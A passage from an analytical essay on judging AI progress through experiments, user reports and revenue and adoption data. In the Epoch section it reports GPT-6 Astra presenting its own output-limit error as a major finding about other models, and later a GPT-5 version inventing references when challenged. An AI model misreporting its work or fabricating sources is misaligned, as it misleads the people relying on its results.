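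The study probably makes AI look somewhat worse than it is in practice. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor reads the reviewer's objections and tries again, and some of the models dated from 2024. The maintainers' approval rate also rose over time, though apparently more slowly than the test scores. The test scores therefore correctly showed improvement, but they overstated how good the agents' work was and probably how fast it was improving.

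### Experiments with software developers

Reviews of finished code do not show whether AI saves time, because people also have to write instructions, wait and correct mistakes. In early 2025, METR tested this directly with 16 experienced developers, whom it paid $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR then compared how long the two sets of tasks took.

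Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been small, but a substantial gain is very unlikely for these developers and tools.

The result applies narrowly, because these developers knew their code extremely well, so a model could add little, and many had hardly used Cursor before. A newcomer to the same project might have gained a lot. The models are also long out of date. The gap between the time developers thought they saved and the measured effect remains more relevant, and it casts doubt on estimates of AI's usefulness that rely on asking people how much time it saves them.

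METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that developers returning from the first study took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals included no effect, and the one for returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

By then the design no longer worked well. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI on half their tasks, and the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose AI would halve the time a developer spends on three of ten tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the developer holds back those three, the experiment will show no benefit from AI. The trial therefore probably underestimated the benefit.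 METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data weak evidence about how much.

A second problem was that some developers set several agents to work at once and did something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. A randomised trial is usually the best evidence, but this one became harder to run because the tools had become more useful. Developers' reluctance to work without them is also evidence that the tools are useful, but it is weaker evidence, given how wrong the first group had been about its own speed.

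### An experiment in the laboratory

Programming is unusual because a model can do all of it on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of physical work in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out a series of biology tasks. About half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet.

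Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five separate tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

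In April 2025, OpenAI's o3, from the same generation of models as those in the trial, outscored 94% of expert virologists on the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about solving problems in the laboratory. The trial gives a reason to be careful with such scores, because a novice may not know what to ask, may describe the problem wrongly, or may lack the manual skill to follow good advice. The trial shows how far expert answers were from practical help in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, and nobody has published a similar trial with the models of 2026, so it would be a mistake to quote the result as a limit on current systems.

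### Work with no answer key

The most realistic evaluations give an agent an open-ended job and have experts judge the result. Epoch AI welcomed the formation of CRUX, a collaboration of researchers who run such evaluations in real settings, "where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded". CRUX also gathers others' earlier one-off experiments. Each of these is more a case study than a benchmark, so readers can see exactly where an agent went wrong but cannot tell how often that would happen.

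Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, applied the approach to research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

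Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be harsh judges when someone else answers their question. Still, the agents did better at the engineering than at the research, and they would have scored well on a benchmark that only checked whether the code ran.

Epoch AI found a similar division when it tested models on its own staff's work. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) included designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models had to meet the standards that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Both did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement.

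In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models. A competent researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably wonder why a fifth of the results were blank. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read.

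Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, since a manager would have sent every one of these pieces back. This helps explain how scores can rise for a long time without much effect on the economy. As long as a person must check and repair each piece, an improvement from 50% to 65% saves only some of the repairs. Once a model meets the whole standard nearly every time, the person can stop doing the task. This had already happened with one basic charting task, which Fable 5.1 usually got right at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped it from the test and now partly automates it. Dropping solved tasks also keeps the average score down, so changes in the average understate progress over the years.

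### The gap between a test and a job

Most of the tests described here leave out the first step of a real job, finding out what the client wants. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the model one set of instructions and accept one set of results, so it can't ask questions or get feedback on a draft. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions included less context. They also excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data or talking to people, though such tasks take up most of the day in many offices. This part of the gap has probably narrowed least, but it is hard to be sure because so few tests measure it.

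Finding information in disorganized files is less of an obstacle for AI models than it was. The best models now pass more than four-fifths of the tasks in the revised APEX-Agents, where a firm's preferred method of calculation may appear only in an old email. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, even though its instructions mentioned them. When Sol did search, its results improved considerably. Failing to search seems to be more a habit than a missing ability, and developers can probably train it away.

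Consistency has improved too. In the first version of APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24% of tasks on a single attempt but only 13.4% on all eight attempts, so requiring eight passes cut its score by nearly half. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of the revised tasks on all four attempts. The best single-attempt score at the time was 68.6%, so requiring four passes cut Astra's score by at most a fifth. Passing four times is easier than passing eight, and the revised tasks were clearer, but the improvement is probably too large for these differences to explain fully. Such gains matter greatly to someone who delegates long jobs, as the earlier calculation with 100-step tasks showed.

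Length alone is no longer a reliable barrier for AI models, at least in software with an exact goal, but the need for professional finish still is. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the legal part of APEX-Agents, where most answers are short pieces of text, with 76.7%. It also led Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys that grades finished memos and marked-up contracts, but with only 27.4%. The two tests use different marking schemes, so the 49-point gap reflects more than the difference in tasks. Still, both tested the same model on legal work, and a law firm that looked only at the higher score would expect much better drafts than it would get.

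## What users report

People who use AI at work notice things that no benchmark was built to find. Forecasters should read their reports the way doctors read case reports, which describe one patient in detail. A case report can reveal an effect that trials missed, but it can't show how common the effect is. The value of a user's report depends on who the user is, which tasks they tried and whether later events support it.

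### A start-up that saw little gain

In March 2025, the founder of a start-up that uses AI to find security flaws in software wrote on an AI forum that recent models had barely improved his product. *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (Romero, 2025) identifies him as Dean Valentine of ZeroPath.

Valentine and three friends had been building the product since June 2024. It has to navigate more code than a model can read at once, work out what the program is meant to protect, and then find where the protection fails. Valentine knew of almost no public benchmark that tested this. The existing ones covered isolated pieces of code or web applications of under 1,000 lines.

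When the company replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the product made fewer basic mistakes and judged the severity of flaws better. Scores on the company's own benchmark soon approached the maximum. The next two Claude models brought a small gain and then a smaller one. OpenAI's reasoning models made no significant difference, although they had done very well on public tests. The product kept improving, but Valentine attributed this to ordinary engineering. Most founders of other AI start-ups he spoke to had similar experiences.

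Valentine's report is better evidence than most complaints about AI. He had money at stake, tested the models on the work he sold, and had worried that the report would reflect badly on his team. But he published no scores, and a benchmark near its ceiling could not have shown much further progress. One reader asked whether he had since made the benchmark harder.

### Cheating, poor tests or models that sound clever

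One of the three explanations Valentine considered was that AI companies were cheating. They had strong motives to exaggerate, and nearly all the benchmarks in their announcements had public test sets, so their models could have been trained on the answers. He guessed that cheating was only part of the explanation.

One reader gave the best reply, pointing to a private test that the search company Kagi runs. One question asks for the capital of Finland but tells the model to answer "Oslo" if the name begins with H. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 69% on the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53%, GPT-4o 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Models ranked in much the same order on public tests, which would be surprising if leaked answers explained most of the public scores.

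Yet Kagi's results also support Valentine. GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Kagi's test, but Valentine had seen his largest gain when he replaced GPT-4o with Claude. An honest test can therefore rank models in the wrong order for a particular job.

That fits his second explanation, that benchmarks miss what makes a model useful. He thought most of them resembled school exams, with questions a model could solve in a few hundred tokens. They hid what he saw as a major weakness, that models could remember new things only by writing them down. He planned to watch how Claude did at the video game *Pokémon*, where players need to recall what they learned half an hour earlier, and how well models handled long tasks in his own work. An OpenAI employee who ran evaluations replied that the gains were real but narrow, with overwhelming evidence of progress in mathematics and tightly defined coding but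 weaker evidence for vaguer tasks. Valentine's task was one of the vaguer ones, so the employee mostly agreed with him.

Valentine also suspected that developers had trained models to sound clever in conversation. Security engineers at large companies already know of more flaws than they can fix, so they want to hear only about flaws attackers could exploit in live software. Even when he explained this in full, models kept reporting "potential" problems. Someone chatting with a model can ignore a doubtful warning, but in a product that passes each answer to the next step, such warnings cause further errors.

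Another developer working on the same problem had a partial remedy. The scaffold can require the model to supply an input that triggers the flaw, then run the program on that input and check whether it reaches the faulty line, a result the model cannot fake. This developer had also seen large gains only from Claude models, so Valentine's experience is less likely to be unique to his company.

But both developers may have got too little out of OpenAI's models. The second admitted that they had not seriously adapted their prompts to those models. Other readers noted that METR had needed a substantially different scaffold for OpenAI's models, and that a scaffold tuned to one model gives that model an advantage. The report is therefore good evidence that switching models had stopped helping this product, but weaker evidence that the newer models were no more capable.

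### How the forecast turned out

Valentine was willing to bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions, would still be unemployable as a software engineer.

Many users reported that coding agents improved sharply that November. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models on his weblog, wrote that the latest ones had crossed an "invisible capability line", where small improvements suddenly put many harder coding problems within reach. In *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's software website, a programmer of almost four decades reports last writing a line of code by hand in late 2025 and shipping plenty of AI-written code since. Willison also recommends an account by Max Woolf, a sceptic who gave coding agents increasingly ambitious projects, from collecting data about YouTube videos to rebuilding scikit-learn, a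 large machine-learning library, in another language.

The best public scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly at the time and gave little sign of this change. In March 2025 users had seen less progress than the tests showed, but by the end of the year they were seeing more. One explanation is that, as the earlier arithmetic showed, a small gain in reliability at each step can turn a long task from a likely failure into a likely success.

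Valentine seems to have changed his mind too. When a reader asked whether Claude Opus 4.5 had changed his experience, he appears to have replied that it was "completely different" and that the flaws the company was finding with OpenAI's newest coding models were "crazy".

Companies that sell such tools are not the best judges of them. When a system called XBOW topped a public ranking of bug hunters, a forum critic pointed out that the ranking counted votes rather than money. XBOW had mostly searched programs that paid nothing for bugs, so it had few competitors.

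The open-source data transfer program curl, which has over twenty billion installations, provides a more independent check because its developers decide which reported flaws are real. In 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent them a long list of possible flaws found with ZeroPath's product and other AI tools. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called them "truly awesome findings". In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison counted 49 completed changes to the code, and ZeroPath (2025) later put the number of valid reports at 170. These results date from October, before the November models, so they may be due largely to engineering.

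*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl by May 2026, probably including a dozen or more for confirmed security vulnerabilities. Someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos later used it to scan the code. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but Stenberg's team accepted only one, of low severity. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing.

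Walker (2026), in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, goes further and argues from this result that the harness matters more than the model. ZeroPath has an interest in that conclusion, and the comparison is unfair because, as Stenberg says, the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. A fair test would run Mythos and ZeroPath's product on the same uncorrected code. Results elsewhere suggest that strong models still find many bugs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

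Whether Valentine would win his bet depends on what "employable" means. Models now do much of the work that software engineers used to do by hand, but the best ones still failed to meet a full professional standard on the tasks that Hong and colleagues took from Epoch AI's staff. Artificial Analysis now treats the exam as a legacy test, but it is unclear when models saturated it. The best score in 2025 was 38%, so coding agents became very useful while they still could not answer most of the exam's questions. The forecast would have misled anyone who took it to mean that exam scores would improve long before programming did.

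### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and at first removed access to GPT-4o and other older models. The newsletter Platformer called the response the largest user backlash in the company's history. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that within days more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it. Many of these users missed a familiar personality. Their complaint was legitimate, but it was weak evidence of whether GPT-5 could solve harder problems.

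People who tried the model on particular kinds of work gave mixed reports:

| Who reported | Task | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Litt, mathematician | Mathematics | No noticeable improvement |
| Jesse Richardson, forecaster | Forecasting elections | Not good at it |
| Scientists, as relayed by OpenAI's chief executive | Research | Able to do real research with it at last |

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, told Newport that he did not hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than those of 2024, despite their better scores. His remark is consistent with Valentine's report but is weaker evidence, because it is second-hand, he named no companies or tasks, and he had predicted this disappointment for years. For programming, the remark was out of date within about three months.

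A week after the launch, Sam Altman told reporters that models were still improving rapidly, but that they had "already saturated the chat use case" and were not going to get much better at it, according to the fuller quotation in Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He was describing a limit on ordinary conversation, which is compatible with fast progress on harder tasks. *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* (Crouse, 2025) took the remark about chat to mean that chatbot capability may have plateaued.

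Even so, he probably exaggerated. One of Newport's readers, who has a doctorate in a narrow field, gave GPT-5's reasoning version a puzzle from work and got a confident but wrong answer. When challenged, the model apologised and supplied invented references, one attributed to the reader. Chat evidently still had room to improve for people who asked difficult questions.

In *GPT-5*, Wildeford wrote that the launch was disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. His own forecasting model had predicted that METR would measure a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from about 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's first estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes and its later, higher one both fall within that interval. Because the interval was wide, this is only modest support for the trend, but it is a more definite test than asking whether GPT-5 felt like a leap. Wildeford left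 his median date for AGI at 2033, though he counted the result against one scenario in which the new training methods behind o3 would produce very rapid gains during 2025.

### Why impressions mislead

Users often give a new model requests that the old one could already handle, so they run into the ceiling effect described earlier. Wildeford thinks this has also weakened Chatbot Arena, because typical voters can no longer tell a good model from a great one.

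Users also tend to compare a model with the last one they used, so frequent releases can make each improvement feel small even when the total is large. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4, but o1 had already gained 15 of those points by December 2024. Someone who switched from o1 to GPT-5 would have seen an improvement of only about 9 points.

Tone can make a model seem better than it is. Thane Ruthenis, whom Willison quotes, suspects that much of the affection for one version of Claude comes from its appealing personality. Ruthenis was also impressed by OpenAI's Deep Research at first because its reports were pleasant to read and seemed full of information, but then decided that most of the content was poor. People also misjudge their own results. The developers in METR's study wrongly thought AI had made them faster.

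Progress on specialist problems is hard for non-specialists to see. In December 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter argued that AI was still progressing but that its progress had become "increasingly illegible", with small gains on everyday tasks and large ones on technical tests that most people could not interpret. That autumn, the mathematician Terence Tao had seen a gain that most users had no way to notice. He gave an early version of o1 a difficult problem in complex analysis and compared the experience to advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student, whereas earlier models had seemed to him closer to an incompetent one.

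Reports on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 divided along similar lines. Mowshowitz found that most feedback was negative despite the model's excellent scores. At Every, a 30-person media company, nobody who tried Astra switched to it from their usual model. Those who tried it found it worse at writing and too quick to stop when building software. But one user said it had finished a mathematics project that had taken two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI progress depending on whether they asked writers or mathematicians.

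### When a report is strong evidence

A report is much stronger when someone runs the same private tasks on each new model. The set should include tasks that current models fail, and graders should not know which model produced which answer. Since a scaffold may work best with the model it was built for, testers should also run the new model in one that suits it.

The person reporting should then publish which tasks the new model gained and lost, as well as the total. If the new model gained eight tasks and lost none, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time between equally good models. If it gained 20 and lost 12, also a net gain of eight, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

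Without such a set, reports of what people did are usually more reliable than estimates of how much AI helped. A programmer can easily misjudge how many hours AI saved, but probably knows whether they have stopped writing code by hand. Stenberg's reports are stronger still, because his team checked the AI's findings and the fixes are public.

Even a good private test covers only one kind of work. A forecaster trying to judge general intelligence needs results from many unrelated jobs, collected from people who agreed to report before they knew how the model would do. Otherwise, most reports will come from people for whom the model did especially well or badly.

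## Usage, adoption and revenue data

The strongest argument for treating adoption as evidence of capability is that a company paying for a model it could drop at any time has a reason to find out whether it works. Praise is weaker evidence, because someone who praises a new model may be mistaken or may stop using it a month later. Good advertising can produce one purchase, but people rarely keep paying for a tool that fails, and they tend to spend more as they find more work it can do. Spending also reflects the judgement of many people who never post about AI and whose work no benchmark covers.

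Anthropic's customers come close to the kind of buyer this argument depends on. In the first half of 2026, 83% of the company's revenue came from customers paying for what they used instead of a fixed subscription, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Many have no long-term contract, as Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Even so, their spending rose more than curiosity alone is likely to explain. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, which means that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, even counting those who had cut back or left.

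Repeated payment is therefore good evidence that a product is useful to the people who buy it. As with the calculator, it is weak evidence of general intelligence unless a forecaster also knows what customers bought, why they bought it when they did, and how many kinds of work they used it for.

### Economic growth as a benchmark

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed economic growth as a much broader test in February 2025. In *Satya Nadella*, Patel asked him what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold in four years. Nadella said he would look at economic growth first. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce that they had reached AGI, and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". He reasoned that if AI resembled the Industrial Revolution, the biggest winners would be the industries that used it,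 not the technology companies that sold it.

The test's one great advantage is that nobody can train a model on the world's economic output, but it would detect AI progress very late. Global output was $118 trillion last year, according to World Bank figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), so 10% growth means nearly $12 trillion of extra output in a year. By the highest figures reported this autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $140 billion a year. Even if their products were worth ten times what customers pay, their value would be little more than 1% of global output.

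Nadella also gave a reason to expect a delay. When Patel asked how quickly companies would put AI agents to work, he said the real issue was "change management". His example was how a multinational made forecasts before personal computers, when faxes and memos went around and people filled in the numbers. A spreadsheet could do the sums at once, but the company had to reorganise the work before it benefited much. Growth of 10% would therefore be strong evidence that AI could do a large share of economically valuable work, as the OpenAI charter's definition requires, but growth of 3% would be compatible with either weak AI or strong AI that companies had not yet learned to use.

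### What the headline figures count

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in January 2026, up from 1 million in 2022. Such figures normally count anyone who used the product at least once in the week, so a person who asked for one recipe counts as much as one who worked with ChatGPT all day. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison, says that 90% or more of users do not pay, which would leave at most about 80 million who do.

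OpenAI calls ChatGPT the fastest-adopted technology in history. The comparison favors ChatGPT because most of its users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection, whereas households that wanted electric light had to wait for someone to lay the cables.

For businesses, the usual source is the US Census Bureau, which regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. When it widened the question to any business function, a bakery using AI only for its advertisements could say yes, and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped from around 10% to around 18%. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. A chart joining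 the two series would show adoption more than doubling, but about two-thirds of the rise would come from the new wording.

Revenue figures for AI companies are often run rates, usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above what it has earned in any year. Anthropic's run rate had reached $30 billion by early April 2026, but its first-quarter revenue was only about $4.7 billion. Both figures can be right, because a $30 billion run rate requires only one month of $2.5 billion in revenue.

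| Company | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Run rate of $2 billion (2023), $6 billion (2024) and over $20 billion (2025) | Its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | Run rate of over $40 billion (August 2026) | Press report |
| OpenAI | Run rate near $70 billion (September 2026) | Unnamed sources, through Axios |
| Anthropic | Revenue of $41 million (2023), $386 million (2024), $4.59 billion (2025) and $16.29 billion (first half of 2026) | Its prospectus |
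| Anthropic | Run rate of over $65 billion (end of July 2026) | One unnamed source, through Reuters |

*OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's come from *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026), which summarises the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. A company faces legal penalties for false statements in such a filing, so the figures in it are more reliable than those in a blog post.

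Later results also support the unnamed source's claim about Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. The $70 billion figure for OpenAI has no such support, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. That figure implies that OpenAI's run rate rose by up to 75% in about seven weeks, unless the two reports counted revenue differently or the earlier one was already out of date.

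Company projections deserve at least as much caution. The forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* reports that Patel later asked Nadella about AI companies' projections of $100 billion in revenue in 2027 or 2028. Nadella answered that there were "all kinds of incentives" in the market. But if the $70 billion report is correct, the projection was not unreasonable.

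### Revenue as a forecasting anchor

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, added revenue to its methods for predicting when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. This is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would have.

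Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found that the leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If *C* is the ECI score of the best model and *R* the leading company's revenue, then

*R* = *R*₀ × 10^((*C* − *C*₀)/15)

where *R*₀ and *C*₀ are today's values. The forecaster guesses how much the leading company would be earning when an Automated Coder arrived, uses the formula to find the matching capability, and then estimates when models will reach it. In their model, the index is rising by about 15 points a year, so the historical relationship implies tenfold revenue growth every year. They expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five to seven times a year.

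A simplified calculation shows which of these assumptions matters most. It starts from revenue of $67 billion a year and uses two illustrative thresholds, $1 trillion and $5 trillion.

| Revenue growth | Time to reach $1 trillion | Time to reach $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 14 months | 22 months |
| Sixfold a year | 18 months | 29 months |
| 4% a month | 69 months | 110 months |

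At the two faster growth rates, a fivefold difference in the threshold moves the date by less than a year, while changing the growth rate can move it by many years. The 4% rate in the last row is analyst Henry Blodget's estimate of Anthropic's growth in September 2026, as reported by The Irish Times. His estimate for February was 88%. A single weak or extraordinary month is a poor basis for a forecast. Growth of 88% a month, for example, would multiply revenue nearly two-thousandfold in a year.

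Lifland and colleagues could reply that they tie revenue to capability, not to dates. If revenue growth slows while models keep improving at the same speed, the Automated Coder need not arrive any later. But then their formula would no longer describe how revenue relates to capability, and forecasters would have to estimate a new one before they could use a revenue threshold to predict a date.

Revenue also tracks model capability only loosely. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew about tenfold and Anthropic's more than a hundredfold, though their best models never differed by nearly that much. A forecaster who measured progress by revenue would have estimated a much faster rate from Anthropic's figures than from OpenAI's.

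OpenAI's revenue may also depend on its computing capacity. Estrada reports that this capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. In each year, its annual recurring revenue came to roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI could have sold more with more computers, its revenue partly reflected how fast it could get data centres running, though it may have built more capacity because demand was growing. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their formula, which ignores changes in the share of computing used to serve customers.

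They were somewhat encouraged that revenue, time horizons and estimates of how much AI speeds up coding all gave similar dates. This agreement would be stronger support if separate teams had done the work, but the same people chose the assumptions for all three methods. They mention that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

The earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested a clearer threshold, the point at which AI coding revenue would soon overtake the combined income of all software engineers. But an AI that did the work for a tenth of the salary could replace every engineer while bringing in only a tenth of that income. Competition between AI companies would push prices down and make the threshold even less reliable.

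### Capability overhang

A capability overhang is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people use them for. Closing it requires people to change what they ask AI to do, unlike unhobbling, which changes which of its abilities a model can use. If the overhang is large, usage figures will understate what AI can do.

In January 2026, OpenAI compared how much ChatGPT Plus subscribers used its reasoning models by counting reasoning tokens, the ones a model produces while working out an answer. All the subscribers had access to the same reasoning models. The user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI reports that its own employees used, on average, 15 times as many as the typical Plus subscriber.

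These ratios show that some people use ChatGPT much more than others, which is true of nearly every product. A library's heaviest users borrow many times more books than the median member, but the median member would not necessarily benefit from borrowing as many. OpenAI itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it does not show the most its tools can do.

The same document offers more direct evidence, reporting that 19% of people who used the paid business version at least once a month had never used its data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. These users can't have decided from experience that the features don't work, because they had never tried them. OpenAI adds that its models could already do about 70% of the tasks in GDPval to an expert standard, but at work employees would have to supply the instructions and files that come with those tasks.

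OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) gives a second estimate, this time comparing companies. In June, the top tenth of firms produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI ranks firms each month by this same measure, so the top group is always ahead and may contain different firms each month. The ranking alone doesn't explain why the gap tripled. The likely reason is a shift from chatbots to agents. An employee who asks a chatbot for a summary may get 500 words, while an agent that reorganises a large program can write hundreds of times as much. By June, OpenAI's coding agent Codex accounted for 64% of the tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT together.

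Token counts are a weak measure of value because a higher count can mean more work, harder work or less efficient work. An agent that spends an hour repeating the same steps uses more tokens than one that finds the answer at once. The two settings that improved GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score also made the model write less, so token counts would have shown the improvement as a fall in use.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells tokens to developers, and *Ending the Capability Overhang* promotes a programme that the company offers to governments. In a post that Estrada quotes, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, interpreted the result to mean that frontier users use "seven times the amount of intelligence". The study counted tokens and did not test whether heavy users got better results, so the ratio does not show that they did.

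### Slow adoption or weak demand?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a detailed account of why adoption lags. It distinguishes inventing a method from making useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories got little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. On this view, better models do not speed up the last stage much, because its pace depends on habits, training, laws and the consequences of mistakes.

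User counts don't show how much people use a product. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the number of weekly users and the Census share can still rise quickly while most work stays the same.

Because technology can spread slowly, low adoption is weaker evidence of low capability, but slow spread doesn't show that hidden capability exists. Evans makes the opposing case in the passage that Willison quotes, arguing that ChatGPT has not changed the lives of people who use it only a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an ordinary day. He thinks OpenAI may be talking about a capability gap to avoid admitting that it lacks "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that meets a definite need.

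Both explanations predict light use, but they differ on what should happen when users get training or a better interface. If there is an overhang, use should grow and stay higher even though the model has not changed. If demand is weak, people will try the new features and then return to their old habits. Evans believes that OpenAI wants advertising revenue partly so that it can give non-paying users its most powerful models, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. This may provide a partial test, because if their use does not grow, a lack of capability was probably not what held them back.

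Business data give the overhang explanation more support. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers has grown 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. The post does not give the starting numbers, so the legal figure could mean a rise from ten people to about a thousand. Even so, the figures suggest that uses spread from engineers to other workers after a delay. The models also changed over those months, so it is impossible to say how much of the growth came from people learning to use existing abilities.

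Even if Evans is right about consumers, low use is weak evidence about general intelligence, because someone with no hard problems to solve has little use for a better model. Altman's remark that models had saturated the chat use case supports this.

### From more use to more output

If adoption reveals useful capability, firms that use more AI should eventually produce or earn more. The evidence from 2026 shows large effects on activity and much smaller ones on results.

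Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software development, where each stage leaves a record. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the highest estimate, the number of releases per unit of coding activity fell by more than half.

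Part of the difference may have harmless explanations. Each release may contain more improvements, and "up to 180%" is the top of a range, so comparing it with a single figure of 30% may exaggerate the contrast. Some companies also write software only for their own staff, who do not download it from a public site. But the same pattern would also be expected if AI wrote code faster than people could review it, or if the extra releases were programs that few people wanted. Better models might eventually remove the limit on review by checking their own work. A more intelligent model would help with weak demand only if it were better at finding out what people wanted.

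McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) finds a similar gap for whole companies. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

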